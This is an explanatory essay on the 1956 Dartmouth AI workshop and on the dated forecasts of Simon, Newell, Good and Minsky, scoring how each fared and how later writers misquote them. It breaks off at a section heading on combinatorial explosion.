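# The 1956 Dartmouth workshop and AI today: what the comparison shows and what it does not

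## What happened at Dartmouth in 1956, and what did the organisers claim?

The Dartmouth workshop was a research project on artificial intelligence (AI) that ran through the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. About twenty people took part, most of them mathematicians and engineers, and many stayed only a few days. Historians often date AI as a field of research from that summer. By the late 1960s several participants had predicted that human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, would arrive within a generation, but it did not. People still cite the workshop in arguments about AI forecasts, some to show that AI researchers promise too much, and others to show that the founders were right about the idea but wrong about the date. Both groups are often imprecise about what the founders wrote and did that summer.

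### The proposal of August 1955

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had the idea for the workshop, and three others joined him. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester ran information research at IBM and had helped design the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably over noisy channels.

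McCarthy also chose the name "artificial intelligence". He and Shannon had been editing a volume called *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a 2006 account, that he was disappointed that so few of its papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He meant the name to focus attention on that goal. It also kept the project separate from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its founder, Norbert Wiener, with whom McCarthy did not want to argue.

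In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men. They based the study on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They divided the problem into seven topics.

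1. Automatic computers. A programmed computer can simulate any machine that does a job. The organisers thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than the capacity of the hardware.
2. Language. Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules, though nobody had worked the idea out precisely or produced examples.
3. "Neuron nets". How could one arrange a set of idealised nerve cells so that they form concepts?
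4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can try every possible answer in turn. That is inefficient, and only fragments existed of a theory that would measure how inefficient.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and a few schemes for this already existed.
6. Abstraction. The organisers wanted to classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine might form them from sensory data.
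7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness, with intuition to guide it.

The topics on language and on neuron nets correspond to two approaches that have competed ever since. In symbolic AI, people write rules, and a program reasons by applying them to symbols that stand for things. Given symbols for "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", the program can use a rule to conclude "Socrates is mortal". A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of its connections from data rather than following rules that people wrote.

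The four organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, although the items in their budget add up to only $13,000. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter of 30 November 1955, he called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp clearly. TechRadar's headline, *The $13,500 that changed the fate of humanity*, therefore gives the amount requested, and the foundation paid a little over half of it.

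Each organiser attached a statement of what he meant to work on, and these statements are more cautious than the proposal's opening page. Shannon wanted to start with models of very simple, harmless environments and work up gradually to tasks such as theorem proving and chess. Rochester had been working on and off for about five years on how a machine could show originality. He saw two routes, copying the brain or writing programs for real problems that call for originality, and expected either to succeed eventually, but he could not tell "how many years or generations it would take". Minsky was more definite. He described a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out actions in it before trying them in the world, and he hoped to have a design nearly ready for programming by the summer of 1956.

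### Eight weeks in Hanover

*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Grace Solomonoff, is the fullest reconstruction of the workshop. She worked mainly from the notebooks of her husband Ray, who took part, and from the notes of another participant, the mathematician Trenchard More. She acknowledges that the account is a "Ray's eye view", which may colour what it says about who influenced whom. The notes are among the best evidence from that summer on dates and attendance.

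According to Ray's notes, the workshop ran for roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, and Minsky's and More's notes agree. Other accounts give six weeks. The Rockefeller Archive Center gives five, which is probably the length of the grant rather than of the workshop.

McCarthy had told the foundation in May to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period. Two of those six never came. According to Solomonoff, only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, but More's attendance record for the fifth week lists More, McCarthy, Ray Solomonoff and Tom Etter, and not Minsky. Ray Solomonoff's list of everyone who attended at some point has twenty entries, one of them a friend of another visitor. A typical daily session had between three and about eight people. They had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves, and usually one person led a discussion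 of his own work.

In March, Minsky wrote to the other organisers that he was willing to bet the group would arrive in "unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but it did not. On 7 August, with under two weeks left, McCarthy asked the others about a shared project in chess, possibly using an IBM 704, but no group project came of it. Ray Solomonoff recorded their responses. McCarthy was "still strong for chess". Shannon found chess interesting but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence. Selfridge, a researcher with links to Wiener's circle, did not think much of the idea but would go along with it. Arthur Samuel, who had a checkers program, thought checkers would do just as well, though he did not seem happy about how to get learning out of checkers either. Rochester preferred to have a machine solve problems from a probability textbook. Minsky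 was "very much against chess" and wanted geometry.

The same page of notes contains one of the few recorded opinions on how soon thinking machines would be any good. Julian Bigelow would tolerate chess or any other approach, but he was "not so optimistic" about how good the machines could be in a few years. In his own summary of the summer, Ray wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that one of the valuable things he took from it was an idea of how poor most thought in the field was. He conceded that his colleagues might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems.

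That last remark reflects a disagreement that continued throughout the sessions. Ray Solomonoff wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find what they had in common. Most of the others preferred to study one well-defined domain in depth, such as chess, checkers, geometry or logic. Such domains gave a program a definite goal, and the most successful program anyone presented that summer came from one of them.

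### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had written a program called the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems were in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and the connections between them. For example, if *p* implies *q*, then not-*q* implies not-*p*. A proof is a sequence of such formulas in which each step follows a fixed rule.

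Because the rules are fixed, a machine could in principle find proofs by trying every permitted step, then every step after that. But if ten steps are possible at each point, a ten-step proof is one among ten billion sequences. This exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets longer or larger is called combinatorial explosion. The participants knew about it. On 23 July the British cybernetician Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rearranged its own connections until it became stable, and More wrote down that the time it took to solve a problem rose exponentially with the number of units. In that discussion, McCarthy thought that search, and how to speed it up, was the only real problem.

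Newell, Shaw and Simon's answer was heuristic search, which looks through possible steps and uses rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. The Logic Theorist stored formulas as structures of symbols and rearranged them to try to reach the theorem it had to prove. The heuristics limited which rearrangements it tried. They can miss a proof that exists, but they let the program finish.

At Dartmouth, Newell and Simon compared the program's output with records of students doing the same task. The students were meant to manipulate strings of symbols by the rules they had been given, without understanding the logic. The match between person and program is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which people rely on what the words mean. The program was still a strong demonstration of a narrower point, that a computer could do work that had required a trained mind, and do it without trying every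 possibility.

McCarthy called the two men the stars of the show. However, they came for only a few days and brought the program with them, so the Logic Theorist was hardly a product of the workshop. The summer itself produced mostly ideas. Minsky sketched a program for proving theorems in plane geometry that would reduce the search by attempting only statements that were true in a diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter built on it and presented a major paper in 1959. McCarthy thought of alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, when he saw Alex Bernstein's unfinished chess program, but Bernstein was unconvinced.

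The workshop also moved people towards symbolic methods. Minsky, who had spent the early 1950s on learning in neural networks, gave them up for this approach. Historians mostly credit Newell and Simon with the general shift, but Minsky credited Ray Solomonoff, whose paper that summer proposed a machine that would predict new patterns of symbols from earlier ones. Minsky wrote this for Solomonoff's memorial pages, so he may have been generous. But Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist had also impressed him less than one might expect because, he told the historian Pamela McCorduck, he had simulated his own geometry program by hand in about an hour.

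### What the organisers claimed

In a popular version of the story, the group set out to solve machine intelligence in one summer. Hertog (2026) writes in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the scientists gathered to "crack the problem of how to make intelligent machines" and that the workshop failed to deliver. According to TechRadar, they hoped to prove their conjecture.

The organisers named four things they would try to get machines to do: use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They did not promise a thinking machine by the end of the summer, but they expected "a significant advance" on "one or more" of these aims if a carefully selected group worked on them together for that time. The conjecture was their starting assumption, and they attached no date to it.

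The most damaging quotation in Hertog's article is misattributed. She writes that McCarthy hoped to bring a model of "such a machine" close to the programming stage by summer 1956, and she describes the machine as one that imitates the human mind. The sentence comes from Minsky's statement, where "such a machine" refers to his own design for a machine that contains a model of its surroundings. Minsky's hope was ambitious, but much more modest than the one Hertog attributes to McCarthy.

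Some private hopes, however, went further than the written claim. McCarthy admitted in 2006 that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI at Dartmouth and had not got one. Ray Solomonoff, in an interview that Hertog quotes, thought McCarthy had expected them to "get something really going by the end of the conference", and laughed. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* reports an impression, drawn from the histories it used, that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work.

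Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assess the proposal as a prediction in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, where it is the first of five case studies. They class it as a plan, which in their scheme is a conditional prediction: if someone carries out these steps, this result will follow. The proposal relied mainly on expert judgement, which they think deserved respect at the time. The four organisers were as expert as anyone in 1955 could be on a machine that did not exist. They had built computers or learning machines, or had done much of the theory. They knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, they broke the problem into sensible parts, and the full text does not read as overconfident.

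Armstrong and colleagues also reconstruct why the four were hopeful, but caution that this is partly guesswork. The four had a record of tackling hard problems by making simple models and then improving them, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody had strong reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. Still, there were some grounds for doubt in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed to the subtlety of the mind, and the early successes of formal methods might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from a machine like it was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

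Their verdict is that the predictions were "very wrong", and that predictions so plausible have rarely failed so badly. They would have been content with the same document plus some admission that parts of the programme might prove hard. The lesson they draw concerns language: the organisers understood concepts like abstraction informally, could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model, and concluded that they could capture all of it. (Armstrong and colleagues added in 2014 that machines still could not do the tasks on the list. For the use of language, that remark has aged.)

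The verdict "very wrong" is hard to apply to the proposal's prediction of a significant advance, because the proposal was a plan and the prediction depended on a selected group working together for a summer. The group never did, so the prediction went largely untested. McCarthy blamed the halved grant and, mainly, the participants, who all had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". "Very wrong" does fairly describe the wider belief behind the prediction, that the methods which had worked on logic and calculation would soon work on language, abstraction and the other problems.

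McCarthy came to much the same view of the difficulty. In 2006 he remarked that "AI was harder than we thought", and wrote that human-level AI still needed new ideas and that there was no well-accepted plan for reaching it. But he did not regard the workshop as a failure. In their notes for *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Chao and Aggarwal (2006) report that in a talk that July he rated the workshop's symbolic role in establishing a field above any specific result, and added that he had not expected this.

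### A warning, or a vindication

In lecture slides from 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses McCarthy's admission that AI was harder than expected for a different purpose. She lists forecasts of human-level machines that Simon, Shannon and Minsky made in the 1960s, then McCarthy's admission, and then Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 forecast that Facebook would get better than human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition in five to ten years. Mitchell uses this order to show that confident people have made such forecasts before, and that an audience should hear the newest one with the old ones in mind.

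Hertog writes of failure, but her article leans towards a favourable view of the workshop. It appeared ahead of the seventieth anniversary, and the Dartmouth professors she interviewed are proud of the college. Dan Rockmore thinks the founders would be "delighted by the turn things have taken". Peter Chin grants that the ideas took time to realise and credits the workshop with making AI research a discipline. On this reading, the founders were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Dartmouth's page for its *What Must Remain Human?* conference, scheduled for 29–31 October 2026, goes further. It describes the conference as a move from the 1956 question of how machines could think to the question of what humans must do now that AI is here.

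Both readings rely on a resemblance or a good outcome without explaining it. Mitchell's sequence of quotations shows that people have been wrong in a similar tone, which is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether Zuckerberg in 2015 was wrong for the same reasons as Simon in 1965, or wrong at all. Anyone who says the founders were vindicated has to specify which direction they were right about. Neuron nets were among their seven topics, and neural networks drive today's leading systems, yet Minsky left that line of work after the summer, and most of his colleagues were working on logic and games.

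Both readings leave out the cause of the past failure. A past failure bears on a present forecast only if its cause is still present. If a bridge fell because its steel was bad, the collapse is relevant to the next engineer mainly if she buys from the same mill. The cause may also lie in how the forecaster reasons. If researchers in the 1960s went wrong because they mistook success on tidy puzzles for progress on everything else, anyone who still reasons that way can make the same mistake, even with better hardware.

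## What did early AI researchers predict, and what came of it?

The 1955 proposal did not predict when machines would think. The best-known dated predictions came over the next fifteen years from four men: Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had brought the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, who had helped to organise the workshop; and I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist who had not attended. People who repeat these forecasts often leave out a condition or change a date, which makes some of them look worse than the originals.

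### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how much stock a firm should hold. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They argued that computers and operations research had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, and that heuristic search would extend them to less structured problems. They then made four predictions for the next ten years.

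1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

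The boldest claim in the talk is separate from the four predictions and has no date. Simon told his audience that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post, quotes this claim and then remarks on how much the two men expected within about ten years, but the ten years applied only to the four predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past forecasts published by Coefficient Giving, notes that Simon gave no timeline for the general claim. He thinks it unclear what Simon meant, though next to the other predictions it sounds like a forecast of very general machines within a few decades. That reading seems fair, but the timeline is a reader's estimate,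 so the claim can't be scored as a missed deadline.

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an anonymous online list of AI predictions, puts the deadline in 1968, ten years after the talk appeared in print. Counting from the speech gives November 1967. The prediction failed by either date, since the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, about forty years after the speech instead of ten. The title was not at stake, but few people would say the prediction remained unfulfilled for that reason.

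Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. The researchers thought they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. Anyone who believed this had reason to treat a computer chess champion as a sign that general intelligence was close, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

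Psychology was closer to what Simon and Newell predicted, because they were already writing theories of that kind. According to the memoir of Newell in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), computer simulation was his main tool for modelling the mind from the autumn of 1955. The first results were the Logic Theorist, a chess program and the General Problem Solver, which he and his colleagues meant to work on many kinds of puzzle. He then spent decades on the limitations that kept such programs from becoming a general theory, and published *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990, twenty-three years after the prediction's deadline. Programs became a respectable form of psychological theory, but most theories never took that form. However, the prediction also allowed for "qualitative statements". If these generously include every theory that describes the mind in terms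 of memory stores and processing steps, the prediction did fairly well.

The music prediction is the hardest of the four to judge, because it depends on critics' opinions and Simon and Newell did not say which critics or how many. By the time Simon spoke, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. From the 1980s, David Cope's program wrote pieces in the style of Bach and other composers that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work. Some people would accept one of these as fulfilling the prediction, but others would say that imitating Bach shows Bach's aesthetic value rather than the program's, so the two groups would not agree on a date when it came true.

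### What counts as an important new theorem?

The second prediction is hard to score because of the words "discover" and "important". The most frequently cited candidate came nine years after the deadline. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand configurations and used a computer to check them all, which would have taken too long for a person to do. The theorem was famous, but mathematicians had conjectured it in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken devised the proof themselves. Some mathematicians distrusted a proof that nobody could check by hand, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified from beginning to end.

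A computer did much more of the work on the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians tried and failed to prove that they are. In 1996 a program by William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof short enough for people to check by hand. But a person had posed the question, and the result was not very important, because little other mathematics depended on it.

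The results that OpenAI claimed in 2026 are much more significant, if they are correct. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model had produced the result that OpenAI claimed a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) lists among the manuscripts a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. It also lists a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, cannot equal zero.

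Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a gap in its reasoning. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's theorem, a smaller but not trivial job. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. As of 7 October 2026, the collection is one day old, too recent for ordinary peer review, so its results do not yet have the standing of the four-colour theorem or the Robbins conjecture.

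If the main results hold up, hardly anyone will dispute that they are important, and Simon and Newell's second prediction will have come true about sixty years late. A strict judge could still object to the word "discover", since people had posed at least the Hodge problem. But Simon and Newell may have meant only finding a proof that nobody had found. In that case, anyone willing to be lenient about importance could say the prediction came true in 1996 rather than 2026.

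### "Any work that a man can do"

In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted it in 1965, and people who know it from the reprint often date it to that year, which makes the deadline appear to be 1985 instead of 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, because of the sentences on either side. Simon was discussing which jobs people would hold in twenty years' time, and he relied on the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or dig two ditches, while a person can write one report or dig one ditch. The machine is better at both. But each ditch costs the machine five reports, and it costs the person only one, so if machine time is scarce, the person should dig. Simon expected people to keep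 their greatest comparative advantage in several kinds of work:

- manual jobs, and the control of machinery such as earth-movers, in rough surroundings that call for flexible handling;
- some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a programme;
- some services that depend on meeting people face to face.

He thought that people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend somewhat more time maintaining the system that did it.

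Muehlhauser is right that readers who quote Simon's famous sentence alone miss half of his meaning. Simon expected people to still have jobs in 1980, and the society in his study of future occupations, which he called "armchair analysis", looks fairly familiar. He wrote that "technologically" machines would be capable of any work, but "economically" people would go on doing some of it. His list of human jobs is quite consistent with machines that could do them all because, as the example of the ditches shows, people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. But the technological claim, which is the one in the famous sentence, was false in 1980. It is still false in October 2026, most plainly for manual work in rough surroundings, which Simon had put first on his list of jobs for people.

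### Good's dates

Good forecast much the same kind of machine four times between 1959 and 1970 and revised his dates, so his forecasts show how one person's expectations changed over more than a decade. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) was based on a lecture he gave to IBM's researchers in December 1958. Perceptrons were early neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt designed to learn categories from examples. Good observed that most work on intelligent machines involved analysing an activity such as chess and then writing a program for it. He was more interested than most of his contemporaries in the other approach, imitating the brain.

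In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if people built such a brain within the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose for illustration that he put the chance of success within the century at 60 per cent, and was 80 per cent sure of his range if it happened. The chance of an artificial brain arriving within that range would then be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. Good did not give these percentages, but with any similar ones, his confident-sounding forecast still left a large chance that no such brain would arrive in the 1970s or 1980s.

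Good thought the brain would matter because, once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could use it to design a better one. The better machine could then design one better still, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of development, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, a baby would need a much larger budget, and a "baby Newton" only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper successor. He guessed that "all this" would come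 about in 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7, plus or minus 1, dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

Good explained how he estimated the cost but not how he chose the year. He started from roughly ten billion nerve cells in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred branches, and noted that his estimate might be too high because electronic parts would be about a million times as fast as a nerve cell. His argument about the lizard doesn't establish a date, because he compared the difficulty of the stages without estimating how long the first would take. He acknowledged that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired.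 He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence would not be limited in this way.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition people still quote. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from experience, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. In this respect, his prediction was closer to the systems of the 2020s than Simon's or Minsky's.

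Good had become more cautious about timing. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine "within the twentieth century". The monograph appeared in 1965, but he had finished the first draft in April 1963, and by then he had already dropped his guess of 1978, published only a year or so earlier. He now expected that by about 1980 the achievements of people working closely with computers would encourage large grants for further development, which puts the ultraintelligent machine itself some time after 1980. Money was part of the difficulty. Simulating every nerve cell in a brain at ten dollars each would cost $100 billion, about two hundred times his central 1962 figure for the whole enterprise. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million before the machine existed.

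By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Eleven years earlier, the middle of his range had been 1979, so the wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four. He revised his forecast in the right direction, but too slowly, since all his dates have passed. Part of the fifteen-year shift may come from a slight difference in definition, because his earlier target, a "really useful artificial brain", may be easier to build than a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

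### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky's earliest forecast in Muehlhauser's collection is guarded. In 1961, when he was 33, he called himself "very optimistic" about machines and intellectual problems, and added that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He thought that Simon and his colleagues agreed. Machines had not surpassed people in general intelligence when Minsky died in 2016, but he had written only that they "may", so it is hard to say he was wrong.

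In a panel discussion that year, Minsky also considered it still possible, although he doubted it, that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could with a larger memory be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". A Samsung phone from 2015 performs nearly three million times as many arithmetic operations per second as the 704. He also said he would bet that a 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. This was a far more modest claim about a narrow task, and he set no deadline for it.

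By 1967 Minsky was more confident. He wrote that machines could already play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics, and deal with problems in ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a machine had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation or understand a story as a child can. Someone who counts the language models of the 2020s as competent in most fields of intellectual work can argue that Minsky was right about thirty years late, though this depends on how many compartments count as "few".

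### The quotation in *Life*

Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast attributed to him. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon have powers beyond calculation. Darrach reported that other researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful and often asked for fifteen years instead.

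Muehlhauser gathered the evidence against the quotation. Two histories of AI, by McCorduck and by Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky objected as soon as the article appeared and wrote a rebuttal. Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach had described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, even though the team was changing computer systems during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

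The article also has errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that with the right equipment and some basic instructions the robot could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely move down a straight corridor.

Minsky may still have made the forecast. A reporter who gets names wrong and exaggerates what a robot can do is unreliable, but may still report some things correctly. Minsky had a reason to disown the forecast, especially after 1978, when the eight years ran out. His rebuttal would be the best evidence of what he objected to in 1970, but Muehlhauser asked whether anyone still had a copy and did not find one. Minsky's later account of his views does not settle the matter either. In the 1997 interview, he recalled sharing John McCarthy's "realism", the view that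 an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977, both after the optimism of the 1960s had faded. In the 1977 remark, McCarthy asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and guessed five to 500 years.

Minsky's own 1967 book is perhaps a better guide to his views. It predicted that the problem would be solved within a generation. To predict three to eight years in 1970, he would have had to shorten his forecast drastically, and nothing else in Muehlhauser's collection suggests that he did. The quotation is probably wrong, at least in its dates. Any list of failed predictions that includes it should note that Minsky denied it.

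### The score

The table leaves out the *Life* quotation, because it is disputed, and Simon's sentence about the "visible future", because it has no deadline.

| Claim | Deadline | When it came true | How far this depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | 1997 | Very little: Deep Blue beat the champion but never held the title |
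| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | 1976, 1996 or, if the results hold, 2026 | Heavily, on "discover" and "important" |
| A computer writes music that critics value (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | No agreed date | Almost entirely, on which critics count |
| Most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Never for programs alone | Heavily, on how loosely one reads "qualitative statements" |
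| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not by October 2026 | Little, if the claim is about capability rather than jobs |
| A really useful artificial brain (Good, 1959) | About 1972 to 1989 | Not by 1989; arguable in the 2020s | Heavily, on "really useful"; the forecast was also conditional |
| Machines as able as Newton set off an explosion in science (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Not by October 2026 | Little |
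| An ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1965) | 2000 | Not by October 2026 | Little, but he claimed only that it was more likely than not |
| An ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1970) | 1984 to 2004 | Not by October 2026 | Little |
| Machines may surpass people in general intelligence (Minsky, 1961) | Minsky's lifetime, to 2016 | Not by 2016 | Heavily, because of "may" |
| Few compartments of intellect remain beyond machines (Minsky, 1967) | About 1992 to 1997 | Not by 1997; arguable in the 2020s | Heavily, on "few" and "substantially solved" |

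None of the claims clearly came true on time, though a lenient judge might accept some music from before 1967. Only the chess claim has both a firm deadline and a firm date of success, so it is the only one whose delay can be measured. It took four times as long as predicted, but multiplying other forecasts by four would be a mistake. Chess turned out to be a problem that a special-purpose machine could solve without general intelligence, and the claims about general intelligence have no agreed date of success, so their delay can't yet be measured.

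### How typical were these forecasts?

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many published predictions back to their original sources. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked from 1956 to 1973, and that some founders' optimism was real. Besides Simon, Good and Minsky, he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Moravec was writing twenty-five years later, so this is weaker evidence than a statement by McCarthy from the time, but it fits McCarthy's admission that he had hoped for a breakthrough at Dartmouth.

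But Muehlhauser also found that later writers commonly exaggerate the optimism of the period. His main examples are Simon's 1960 sentence, quoted without its context, and the quotation in *Life*. Smaller mistakes are easy to find. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces a recollection by someone who laughed at the chess prediction. He says Simon made it in 1956, in an inaugural address as president of the society, but Simon made it in a banquet address in November 1957. The error is harmless in itself, but it moves the deadline a year earlier, and others can easily copy it.

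Some forecasts of the time were more cautious, and people quote them less. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a study group on the future needs of the US Air Force had estimated it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military importance. Licklider expected people and computers to work in close partnership until then. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

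Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of when human-level machines would arrive, and that the first survey of computer scientists on the question dates from 1972. Of the 65 individual forecasts in a collection he examined, only five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. He warns that the collection is incomplete and probably biased towards forecasts that were easy to find.

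The missing dates are hard to interpret. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was. There were sceptics, including Claude Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop. But a researcher could also leave dates out of a technical paper and still privately have high hopes, as McCarthy did in 1956. The published record does show that a few prominent people made bold forecasts and that most of their colleagues left none that can be scored.

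## Why was progress slower than they expected?

The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s had seen the Logic Theorist prove theorems and other programs play checkers or solve puzzles, so it seemed reasonable to expect programs to handle harder versions of the same tasks. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." The laboratory had plenty of new methods, but they didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. There were several reasons, and they did not all affect the same programs.

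### Combinatorial explosion

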